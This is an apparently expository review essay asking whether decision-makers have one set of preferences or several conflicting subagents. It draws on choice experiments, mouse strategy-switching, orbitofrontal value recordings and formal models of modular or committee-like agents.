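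Finding conflicting preferences requires pooling choices from two settings and checking whether the combined score drops. When Chen and colleagues pooled supermarket purchases made at meal times with those made at other times, the score fell 0.035 below the lower of the two separate scores, compared with a drop of 0.030 for random splits of the same purchases. Spring purchases also differed from those of autumn and winter, and discounted purchases from full-price ones, but working days did not differ detectably from days off. The detected differences were tiny. A single set of preferences that includes a taste for fresh vegetables would explain why shoppers shifted towards vegetables in spring, when most are at their freshest.

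### Preferences that depend on the question

Larger conflicts appear when experimenters ask for the same preference in two ways. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. For example, someone might choose the safe bet but price it at $7 and the risky bet at $9. She then prefers the safe bet to the risky bet, the risky bet to $8, and $8 to the safe bet, so her preferences form a circle. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. If so, the way experimenters ask about a preference helps to create it.

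In 1969, Amos Tversky found circular preferences without changing the question. His gambles ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Some students usually took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, since the odds looked about the same, but took the better odds when choosing between the two ends of the range. Tversky had picked these students because an earlier session suggested they were prone to such cycles, so his result shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

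People also choose differently when they face the same pair again, which makes cycles hard to interpret. Tversky's standard was that if someone picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, she should pick A over C at least half the time. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2010 and 2011 that even a person who is never intransitive can fail this. Suppose she ranks the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. She then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. They proposed a test that anyone who is never intransitive would pass, in which the rate of choosing A over B plus the rate of choosing B over C, minus the rate of choosing A over C, may not exceed 1. Her total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. They concluded that this kind of variation accounts for much of the apparent intransitivity.

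This defence preserves transitivity at each moment, but it may not save the unified account. If a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next, a defender of the patchwork account could say she has several rankings rather than one. The unified account survives if the variation is small and random around one ranking. Some of the variation also comes from indifference. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), over 70% of participants reversed some of their choices, while 26% fitted a single ranking perfectly, and more than half of that 26% were indifferent between some options.

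Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate noise from real cycles. People choose more slowly and erratically the closer they are to indifference, so a cycle that comes from noise should include at least one slow choice. In one existing dataset, participants on average broke Tversky's standard on about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and in 54% of those every choice was fast. In a second dataset the figure was 90%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also give a formal version of the test that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, and still find a substantial number of cycles. Regenwetter's kind of variation does not explain these cycles, so at least some people's preferences are cyclic.

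The most common cycles came from people who accepted a series of small trades, such as a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, and then undid them in one large trade. Near-indifference at each small step doesn't explain these cycles, since the method screens out cycles of that kind, but a single way of comparing options still could.

### Mice that change strategy

It is hard to tell from a few dozen choices whether a person alternates between policies, but mice will make thousands. In a typical experiment, a mouse judges a sight or sound and responds left or right for a reward. Trained mice still get some easy trials wrong. Researchers used to treat these "lapses" as random errors by an animal with one strategy.

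Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, instead fitted a model in which the animal can be in one of several hidden states. Each state has its own policy:

p(right) = σ(w₁ × stimulus + w₂ × previous choice + … + bias)

Here σ is the function that turned numbers into probabilities in the pigeon model, and the weights differ between states. In one state the stimulus may have a large weight, and in another the bias may outweigh it. The model also has a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state on the next trial. If a mouse has a 0.98 probability of staying in its state on each trial, it stays for 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50, trials on average.

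The pattern of errors distinguishes switching between states from noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse spends half its time in an engaged state, where it errs on 5% of trials, and half in a biased state, where it errs on 40%. It errs on 22.5% of trials overall, and if the errors were independent, that rate would be the same after an error as after a correct response. But if each state lasts many trials, an error suggests that the mouse is in the biased state, so the chance of another error rises to about 36%, compared with about 19% after a correct response.

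Adding states to a model always improves its fit to existing data, so researchers need a safeguard against adding too many. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, which uses the same kind of model, describes the usual method. The researchers fit the model to about 80% of the sessions and choose the number of states that gives the best predictions for the rest. States that describe only noise in the fitted sessions will not improve those predictions.

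Ashwood and colleagues found one engaged state, in which the mice relied heavily on the stimulus, and several biased states, in which they often made errors. The states lasted tens to hundreds of trials, and the mice often switched several times in a session. The states were similar across mice, and the researchers also found interleaved strategies in human data.

This switching is good evidence against one fixed policy, and it bears directly on the patchwork account because the biased policies hardly use the information that earns the reward. It is weaker evidence of separate goals. Ashwood suggested to Medical Xpress (2022) that the mice might be exploring or saving limited energy, and one set of goals could govern the switching in either case. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* found similar switching in tasks with sounds and pictures and linked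 it to how alert the mice were, so a drowsy mouse may be doing the same task badly. However, *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* refers to work in which mice relied on distinct neural circuits in different states, which a difference in effort alone would not predict.

### From choices to mechanisms

In an example from Echenique, two shoppers, Alice and Bob, get the same GARP score, though Alice seems much closer to having one set of preferences. Each has a self called Hyde, who always spends 10% of the money on the first of two goods, and a self called Jekyll, who always spends 90% on it. Bob's selves take turns shopping, while Alice's Hyde shops nine times out of ten. At the prices in the example, both shoppers score 0.8.

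The same two selves can also make perfectly consistent choices. Suppose they split every budget in half and each spends one half. Hyde spends 10% of his half on the first of two goods and Jekyll spends 90% of his, so together they always spend 50% of the money on each good. A single utility function, the product of the two quantities, fits these purchases exactly, so an economist who saw only the receipts would conclude that they came from one consistent shopper.

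People can also pass a GARP test by following a simple rule. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their test on economics graduate students and faculty, most of whom picked only chips or only juice because they knew this would satisfy GARP. They were mainly trying to avoid embarrassment, and their choices were a poor guide to which snacks they liked.

Even a single decision process can produce choices that don't fit one set of preferences. In salience theory, people give extra weight to whichever difference between two options stands out most. The prize may stand out when A is compared with B, and the odds when A is compared with C, so the same process can produce reversals and cycles. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) tried to count the rules behind people's choices between lotteries. He used eight simple rules, such as taking the lottery with the better worst outcome. Two of the eight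 were "take the left option" and "take the right option", so that every choice would match at least one rule.

In the largest dataset, with 686 people, a few rules covered more of the choices than standard utility models predict. For slightly over half the participants, this concentration was higher than even the best predictive model of such choices produced. Salience alone accounted for about 40% of the extra concentration, and salience plus a rule of going by the most likely payoff accounted for 71%. But the extra was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was smaller still in the other two datasets. A rule can also match a choice made for another reason, so Seror's count measures how compactly simple rules can summarise the choices and does not identify the processes behind them.

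## Recordings of value and decisions in the brain

Researchers can't tell from choice data alone how a brain arrives at a choice, but they can record its activity while it chooses. Many have looked for a common currency, a single scale on which the brain rates every option, whether food, money or a day off, before taking the one with the highest rating. Economists need only assume that people choose as if they had such a scale. Neuroscientists who propose a common currency make the stronger claim that some neurons encode the ratings and that choices depend on them.

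Hunger, thirst and the wish for money may start in different parts of the brain. If the brain converts them into the same units before it acts, the unified account has a mechanism as well as a description. Controllers could still conflict. In Dayan and colleagues' model, the pigeon's two controllers value grain equally, but the bird still loses grain by pecking.

### Neurons that follow the value of juice

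If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice about as often as two drops of apple juice, the two offers are worth about the same to it. A neuron that tracks value should then respond equally to both, although they differ in taste, amount and appearance on the screen. *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reported such neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others which juice it chose. A later review, *Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Padoa-Schioppa and Conen), argues that these three groups of neurons are enough to produce a decision, and that the orbitofrontal cortex makes it.

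In people, the evidence comes mostly from brain scans. A 2009 experiment (abstract quoted in Bownds 2009, *Where our brain computes value*) scanned people while they made real purchasing decisions about food, other goods and gambles for money. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how much people valued each option in all three categories. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Levy and Glimcher (2011) had people choose between amounts of water, food and money, and distinguished activity specific to one kind of reward from activity that tracked value in general. Their meta-analysis, *The root of all value* (2012), again pointed to part of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex. But a scanner pools the activity of many neurons, so separate populations for food and money could lie side by side in that area and look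 like one.

### Changing a monkey's choices with a current

All of this evidence is correlational. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested for causation by applying an electric current to the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that chose between two juices. One of the researchers told Washington University in St. Louis that this is difficult because neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so a current drives both.

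In one experiment, researchers showed monkeys two offers one after the other. A strong current of at least 100 microamperes during the first offer pushed choices towards the second (29 sessions), and the same treatment during the second offer pushed them towards the first (25 sessions). The researchers think the current disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen. The current also made choices more erratic when applied during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two.

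The other experiment tried to raise values instead of disrupting them. It relied on range adaptation, meaning that these neurons stretch their firing rates to cover whatever range of values is on offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that juice A's offers range in value from 0 to 4 and juice B's from 0 to 8, and that a current raises firing in both groups by a tenth of its full range. This is equivalent to adding 0.4 to the value of A and 0.8 to the value of B, so the monkey should shift towards B. If one drop of A was worth two drops of B before, the break-even amount of B, ρ, now satisfies

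2 + 0.4 = ρ + 0.8

and falls to 1.6 drops.

Two monkeys chose between juices in 97 sessions of about 500 trials each. On roughly half of the trials, the researchers applied a 50-microampere current for one second while the offers were on the screen. The shift in choices correlated with the difference between the ranges (at least 0.34 across sessions), though this leaves most of the variation between sessions unexplained. The effect also appeared in 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions in which the juices and the electrode stayed the same and only the ranges changed, so a peculiarity of one juice or one site is an unlikely cause.

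A strong current can also affect nearby fibres that connect other regions, so Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used only 5 to 15 microamperes. The exchange rate between the juices did not change. Choices became more erratic when the current was applied during the second offer (42 sessions), but not during the first (49 sessions), as expected if it disturbed the comparison without changing the values themselves.

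Together, these experiments make it hard to treat the neurons' activity as a by-product of choosing. They are weaker evidence for a value scale that covers all choices, because every option was a drink, and a controller concerned only with drinking could have produced the results. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that he thinks the same circuit handles investments, votes and marriages, which goes far beyond what the monkey experiments tested.

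Range adaptation also complicates the simplest version of the hypothesis, because the same firing rate stands for different values on different days. If the rest of the brain did not correct for this, offering one juice in a wider range of amounts would change the monkey's preferences. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, found that it does not, and concluded that the decision circuit corrects for the range. On this view, the circuit as a whole represents value on a common scale, and a single neuron's firing rate does not indicate value by itself.

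### Switching the region off

If choices depend on values in the orbitofrontal cortex, switching off this region should make an animal choose badly. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part of the region in rats that were choosing between foods, and the rats' choices did not change. The same treatment did disrupt the rats' performance on a different task, so the treatment was working. The group had already obtained the same result with the outer part of the region.

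Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, report that switching off the outer part of this region did change how rats chose between foods. Normally, when rats had eaten one of the foods beforehand, their choices shifted according to how much they liked it, but this relationship disappeared. The rats also took longer to settle on a preference between two familiar foods they had never been offered together. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the region holds a map of the task, from which the brain can work out values when it needs them. They add that studies with a loose definition of value have found value signals almost everywhere in the brain, even in the cerebellum.

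Other experiments have found otherwise. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found that switching off the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted choices between juices, and the mice instead repeated their last choice or licked on one side. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum to make economic decisions. The dorsomedial striatum is the region whose loss makes rats habitual early in training.

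Training may explain part of the conflict. A rat that has chosen between the same two foods hundreds of times could rely on a stored response, and need the orbitofrontal cortex only when a food's value has changed or the pair is new. If so, the brain has at least two ways of making the same choice, and only one of them involves working out what the options are worth.

### Whether the signals are values at all

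In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can calculate values when it must, but doubt that it usually does. They define value as a single number that an option has on its own, in units that apply to every kind of good.

One objection to treating the recordings as evidence that neurons encode value is that many other things rise and fall with value. A better offer attracts more attention, provokes more vigorous movement and is more surprising. Activity may also encode which option is present. If a neuron responds to each of three options at an arbitrary rate, there are six possible orders for those rates. One order rises with value and one falls with it, so a third of such neurons would seem to track value by chance. Real recordings contain neurons whose activity rises with value, others whose activity falls with it, and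 many that show no relationship.

In an early experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a neuron's activity reflects the result of a comparison, so it cannot also be an input to that comparison.

This objection is weaker against Padoa-Schioppa's results than against most. His monkeys saw each juice in many amounts, so an arbitrary code for identity would seldom rise steadily with value, and a 2008 study by his group found that responses stayed more stable when the alternative changed. Hayden and Niv reply that most studies find the opposite.

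They also argue that choosing does not require values. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, take the cheaper one if the gap is large, and consider the neighbourhood only if the gap is small. A rule of this form, the priority heuristic, reproduces several well-known patterns in choices between gambles, including some circular preferences. When experimenters let people decide what to look up, people tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next. To work out an option's value, they would instead look at all of its features before moving to another option.

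Honeybees choosing a nest site show how a value signal could appear without any individual calculating it. Each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features, and does so badly. If a site seems good enough, she signals this to the others, and support builds for competing sites until one wins. An observer measuring support for each site would find that it correlates with the site's quality, although no bee has combined all the features.

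The alternative closest to the patchwork account is that animals learn policies directly. In a standard model, the actor-critic, a "critic" learns how much reward to expect in a situation, and an "actor" becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than expected. For example, if four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always earns the most juice possible, but its strengths don't reflect that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

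A 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues supports this. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. When they later had to choose between the option that won less often in the first pair and the one that lost less often in the second, they tended to choose the second. That option had a lower value, but it was the better choice in its own pair, so a policy would favor it there.

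This evidence is strong against fixed values but weaker against values in general. The brain might rate each option relative to the others in its setting, and Hayden and Niv admit that such models can explain some similar context effects. The critic also needs some way to add up different rewards. Hayden and Niv say that this sum need not be consistent or transitive. Still, an animal whose separate policies all learned from one reward signal would be more unified than the patchwork account suggests.

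Their last argument is that choices alone cannot show whether a neuron encodes value or only preference. Researchers infer value from choices and then look for activity that matches it, so even a perfect match cannot distinguish the two unless value is defined by something other than choice. Training people to attend to an item can change both their preference for it and their orbitofrontal activity, although the item's worth has not changed. Stimulation does not solve this problem, because a current that raises preference would have the same effect on choices as one that raises value. It can still test predictions that follow from a particular scale, as the experiment with unequal ranges did.

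### Decisions across the mouse brain

Most of these experiments covered one region, but the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between laboratories in Europe and the United States, sampled nearly the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, made with 699 probe insertions across 279 areas. The recordings yielded 621,733 units, including 75,708 well-isolated neurons. Some of the other units mix signals from several neurons. The main analysis used 201 regions.

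Mice turned a wheel to centre a patch that appeared on the left or right of a screen. They got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a pause for a wrong one. For stretches of about 50 trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time. The mice were right on 81.4% of all trials and on 58.7% of those where the patch was invisible, so they had learned which side was more likely.

In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, activity in many regions predicted which way it would turn. After the researchers controlled for the patch and the more likely side, the firing of 4% of neurons still correlated with the choice, compared with 0.5% for the side of the patch. These neurons were in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Many earlier studies of such decisions had focused on the cortex, basal ganglia or midbrain, but some of the strongest signals were in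 the hindbrain. Nearly every region had reward signals, though these may partly reflect licking. Wheel speed could be decoded from activity in 163 of the 201 regions. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that no small set of systems produces the behaviour alone.

The unified account can easily explain this spread. Once a decision starts to form, regions that prepare the paws, adjust posture or predict the feel of the wheel need information about it. In some earlier experiments, silencing regions with decision signals had little effect on behaviour, so some of these signals may be copies of signals from elsewhere.

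The patchwork account can explain it too, since many controllers could each favour left or right and together produce the movement. The task does not bring these controllers into conflict, because each trial has one reward and one correct turn. The laboratories also recorded with at most two probes at a time and pooled many sessions to compare regions. The resulting map shows where choice signals usually occur, but it would be hard to find in it two regions that favoured opposite turns on the same trial.

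### What a recording would have to show

In a 2016 experiment, Rich and Wallis could tell from a monkey's orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres, was on offer. But the activity might have encoded which familiar outcome was coming rather than its value. Hayden and Niv propose testing this with addition. If the activity encodes value, two offers of 0.05 millilitres shown together for the first time should produce the same pattern as a single offer of 0.10. The pattern for a picture should also stay the same if the monkey comes to prefer it merely from seeing it often, with no change in the juice it predicts. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried the addition test.

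A positive result with juice alone would establish a scale for juice, but a common currency also has to cover different needs. Simulated agents that keep a separate value for each need can behave sensibly, so sensible behavior doesn't show that a brain has a common currency. Researchers could measure how much food a thirsty monkey treats as equal to a given drink, and check whether the two offers produce the same activity. They could then let the monkey drink its fill and check whether the activity matches the new rate at which it trades food for drink, including for pairs of offers it has never seen.

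Even a scale that passed would have to control what the animal does. The pigeon that loses grain by pecking would be a good subject because it acts against its own interests. If the signal favoured withholding on the trials when the bird pecked, the bird would have a scale of value that did not control its pecking. Evidence for several scales would be harder to get. Researchers would need to record two signals at once that ranked the same two options in opposite orders, and then show that strengthening either signal shifted the animal's choice towards the option that signal ranked higher.

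## Mathematical models of divided decision-makers

Experimenters would struggle to record two value signals that rank the same options in opposite orders. Theorists can instead model a decision-maker made of separate parts, and calculate whether it chooses well and whether its choices would reveal the parts.

### Minsky's society of simple processes

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, tried to explain how a mind could arise from mindless parts. He calls the parts agents, but they are much simpler than the agents of economics. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents, which find a place to start, add blocks, and stop when the tower is tall enough. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, get it and put it in place. Minsky calls a group of agents that work together on a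 job an agency.

In Minsky's model, a child's mind contains agents that can conflict, such as Builder, which builds towers of blocks, and Wrecker, which knocks them down. Both work under an agent for playing with blocks, and play competes with eating and sleeping. Minsky's principle of noncompromise holds that the longer an agent's subordinates disagree, the weaker that agent becomes against its rivals. If Builder and Wrecker keep disagreeing, the child may therefore go and eat instead of compromising between building and smashing.

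Minsky also thought that agencies influence each other indirectly. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, by Kaj Sotala, quotes a passage in which Minsky is bored and sleepy while working on a problem. He imagines that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it, and becomes angry enough to keep working. Minsky explains that "my agency for Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep". He argues that if Work could switch off Sleep directly, people would soon wear out their bodies, so evolution must have removed the direct connections.

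In the book, Minsky does not say how to measure an agent's strength, how quickly disagreement reduces it, or how to identify the agents in a real brain, so his principle fits both the child who leaves to eat and the child who keeps playing. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) offers a missing account of how the parts might learn. It proposes that the brain trains many networks on many cost functions, which are measures of error that learning reduces, and compares the result to Minsky's society.

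### Why an efficient brain might contain conflict

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) found through mathematical analysis that, under natural physiological limits, the best decision-making structure can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with each other, even though the whole has a single purpose. Natural selection might be expected to remove such conflict because it wastes time and effort, but it can arise even when selection acts only on the whole animal.

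A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how a limit can have this effect. Suppose an animal should stay at a feeding place only if the value of the food outweighs the danger. With unlimited wiring, every part of its brain could receive signals about both food and danger, and all the parts would favour the same action. Suppose instead that each part can receive only one of these signals, and a final stage can only compare the strength of two pushes. The best design then has one part that pushes for staying as strongly as the food is valuable, and another that pushes for fleeing as strongly as the place is dangerous.

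If the food is worth 3 and the danger costs 5, the two parts push in opposite directions and the animal correctly flees. If the food part doubled its push to 6, the animal would stay and gain the food but lose 2 overall. Each part behaves as if only its own signal mattered, and the animal does best when neither part always determines the action. This kind of conflict is compatible with the unified account, because the parts can favor different actions while the whole design serves one goal.

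*Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two designs with three modules each. In the unitary design, all the modules are connected, so a harmful mutation in any of them changes what the animal does. In the modular design, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and a third module picks the recommendation closer to its own reference action.

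Suppose the best action is 10 on some scale. After mutations, one adviser recommends 10, the other recommends 4, and the third module has a reference of 8. The third module picks 10, so the animal acts correctly even though two of its three modules are faulty. If both advisers recommend 10, the third module's reference does not matter. In general, every mutation affects behaviour in the unitary design, while in the modular design the number of mutations that affect behaviour is at most the number in the worst-affected module. For example, if the three modules have 2, 1 and 1 mutations, at most two affect behaviour, compared with all four in the unitary design.

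Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment a modular population grows faster in the long run than a unitary one, even if both designs use the same energy. Many of its members have advisers that disagree, but almost all of them still act alike. When the environment fluctuates, the unitary design benefits from responding more precisely, and the modular design does better only if its own precision is above a critical level. Disagreement between advisers then becomes useful because it makes individuals respond differently to a change that none of them detected, so some are likely to respond well.

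The result in a stable environment follows almost directly from the assumption that every mutation harms the unitary design. The comparison leaves out a unitary brain with a spare copy of its circuits, which might do as well. Bisin and Iantchev see their results as support for economic models in which a far-sighted planner restrains a short-sighted doer. But a planner and a doer have different goals, whereas the two advisers start with the same correct action and come to differ through mutation. The model gives a better reason to expect spare mechanisms than separate goals.

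### One learner against four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) simulates an agent with separate goals built in. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different point. It has four internal levels, such as food and water, which start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. Each level rises when the agent stands on the matching resource and otherwise drains by 0.004 per step. The agent sees only the squares around it and has 30,000 steps to learn while its levels run down.

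One version has a single neural network, which gets a reward whenever the four levels, taken together, move closer to their targets. The other has four smaller networks, which together have as many adjustable parameters as the single network, and each gets a reward only for its own level. Each of the four networks estimates how much future reward every possible move will bring, and the agent takes the move with the highest total. If the food network rates north at 5 and south at 1, and the water network rates north at 2 and south at 4, their ratings add up to 7 for north and 5 for south, so the agent goes north.

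Learning agents usually need a period of random moves, or they settle on the first tolerable behaviour they find. Dulberg and colleagues let the share of random moves fall from 100% to 1% over periods of 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods. The four learners did as well with a one-step period as the best single learners did with long ones. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because, when the food network controls the agent, the water network learns from places it would not have chosen to visit.

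The four-learner agent also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above any level the agent had encountered. The single learner then lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the four learners were hardly affected. A later study by the group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that the modular agent had similar advantages in a range of changing environments and coped well as the number of needs grew.

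The test with the fixed level is less convincing than it looks, because the two versions use different reward formulas. A network with one need has a drive equal to the square of its distance from the target. The single learner's drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. If one level moves from 2 away to 1 away and the others are on target, both formulas give a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. Now fix another level at 20, which is 15 from its target. The separate network still gets 3, but the single learner gets

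√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.03

The stuck level therefore makes the single learner's reward for everything else about ninety times smaller. A single learner whose drive was the sum of the squared distances would still get a reward of 3, so the failure may come from the formula rather than from having only one learner. The formula is less likely to explain the exploration result.

Adding up the estimates also assumes that they are in the same units. An agent that adds a food score to a water score has a common currency, even though it calculates the total only when it compares actions. Dulberg and colleagues cite Hayden and Niv's doubts about a common currency as a reason to consider modular designs, but the design they propose still has one.

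### Modules fitted to people walking

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, fitted a modular model to the behaviour of 25 people who walked across a virtual room, 8.5 by 7.3 metres. The room contained a path, blue spheres to collect and red cubes to avoid. The researchers asked the participants, who received no money, to follow the path in every condition. In three of the four conditions, they also asked them to avoid the cubes, collect the spheres, or do both.

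The model has one module for each of the three tasks. A module values a step by how close it brings the walker to an object:

value = r × γᵈ

Here *d* is the distance to the object after the step, *r* is the reward the walker attaches to that kind of object (negative for obstacles), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The lower γ is, the faster an object loses influence with distance. The model adds up the values for all objects and modules. Zhang and colleagues estimated *r* and γ for each person from three walks, then predicted the fourth walk, in which the objects were in new places. They measured the average angle between the predicted direction and the direction the person took.

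| Instructions | Modular model | Modular model with γ fixed at 0.99 | Model without modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 17.9° | 18.2° | 53.9° |
| Path and obstacles | 27.4° | 27.6° | 53.4° |
| Path and targets | 27.0° | 28.6° | 59.9° |
| All three | 27.7° | 31.6° | 51.1° |

The estimates also carried over between conditions. Combining each person's values from the two conditions with two tasks gave an average obstacle reward of 0.415, compared with 0.422 estimated directly from the condition with all three tasks. People seem to handle the combined tasks using parts that stay much the same across conditions.

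The poor results of the model without modules are weaker evidence about how people decide than the table suggests. That model had to learn the value of every combination of positions from about 100 data points per walk, so it may have failed for lack of data. The modular model can also describe someone with one set of goals who wants to reach the end of the path, touch spheres and avoid cubes, and who adds up the gains and losses.

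The discount factors raise a difficulty for a single set of goals. In the condition with all three tasks, targets had an average reward of 0.180 and an average discount factor (γ) of 0.768, while obstacles averaged −0.422 and 0.679. Suppose *d* is measured in strides, which are roughly the size of the model's grid squares, and a target and an obstacle are side by side. At eight strides, the target is worth about 0.022 and the obstacle about −0.019, so the pair attracts slightly. At one stride, they are worth 0.138 and −0.287, so the pair repels. A walker with these values would set off towards the pair and then turn away, although nothing in the room had changed. Economists describe a similar reversal when someone plans to save next month and then spends the money.

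### A committee in which every member has a veto

The modules so far settle conflicts by adding up their values. The whole behaves differently if each part can instead block any change. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth imagines an agent that prefers any topping to a plain cheese pizza, and both toppings to one. It will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the person who could not rank medicine against music, so no utility function over pizzas describes them.

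A committee of two describes them exactly. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, and the committee accepts a swap only if neither member loses by it. Write each pizza as a pair of scores, with the pepperoni member's first:

- plain cheese is (0, 0)
- pepperoni is (1, 0)
- mushroom is (0, 1)
- both toppings is (1, 1)

The committee will swap cheese for any other option, and either single topping for both toppings. It will not swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member's score would fall from 1 to 0.

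Nobody can run a money pump on this committee. It accepts only swaps that leave every member at least as well off, so if the members care about money, no series of swaps can return them to the same pizza with less money. Conversely, Wentworth shows that if an agent's preferences over a finite list of options contain no cycles, some committee of this kind represents them. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

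Wentworth thinks people are divided decision-makers because their choices depend on how they reached their current situation. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but the reverse when arriving from Philadelphia. A financial market behaves similarly. The same prices can occur with different distributions of wealth among traders, which lead to different trades, and the traders will not redistribute their wealth to make the market's choices consistent. Wentworth bets that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than one.

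The proof does not directly support the bet, because a committee can fit someone's choices without existing in the brain. The proof also does not cover the people in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' data whose preferences are cyclic.

### Contracts between the members

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued against Wentworth's earlier conclusion. A committee with vetoes never loses by trading, but it passes up gains that its members could share, so members who can make agreements in advance have a reason to give up their vetoes.

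Suppose a two-member committee will get one of two offers tomorrow, with equal chances. One offer raises the first member's utility by 3 and lowers the second's by 1. The other raises the second's by 3 and lowers the first's by 1. If each member can veto an offer, the committee will reject whichever one arrives, and neither member gains anything. If they agree today to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, so both should make that agreement.

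The agreement amounts to accepting any swap that raises the sum of the two utilities. The committee can now rank any two options by that sum, so its preferences are complete. They would still be complete if the members agreed to give one member's utility more weight. By this argument, incomplete preferences are unstable in a system whose parts can make binding agreements.

Contracts can unite the parts of a brain only if something holds each part to the deal, because a part that loses out would later want its veto back. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) questions whether a brain's subagents, even with more intelligence and better communication, would use such contracts to form a whole that reliably pursued what the person would want on reflection. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes models in which simple utility-maximising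 agents, linked in a network, generally miss the arrangement with the highest total utility because their interests conflict.

Agreement may also be impossible in principle. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a network as a group of subagents that pool their probabilities for different outcomes, and identifies when every subagent strictly gains from pooling. This never happens when there are only two outcomes or when the group averages the probabilities. It can happen with three or more outcomes if the group multiplies the probabilities and rescales them, but for some groups no weighting of the subagents benefits them all.

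Learning or natural selection could have the same effect as a contract, without any negotiation. If a brain changes in ways that improve the animal's overall success, it will tend to lose vetoes that do more harm than good. The case for contracts is therefore strongest where the whole animal has long experience of the trade-offs, and weakest for new or rare choices.

### Three voters who go round in a circle

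A committee can also decide by majority, and then its preferences can form a cycle, which is worse than being incomplete. Suppose a tired, hungry person with a deadline has three subagents, which rank three options as follows.

| Subagent | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Eat | Work | Sleep |
| Work | Work | Sleep | Eat |
| Rest | Sleep | Eat | Work |

Suppose a person has three subagents, Food, Work and Rest, that choose between activities by majority vote. Food and Rest prefer eating to working, Food and Work prefer working to sleeping, and Work and Rest prefer sleeping to eating. Each subagent's preferences are consistent, but the person's preferences form a cycle, so someone could charge the person a fee for each switch to a preferred activity and keep collecting forever.

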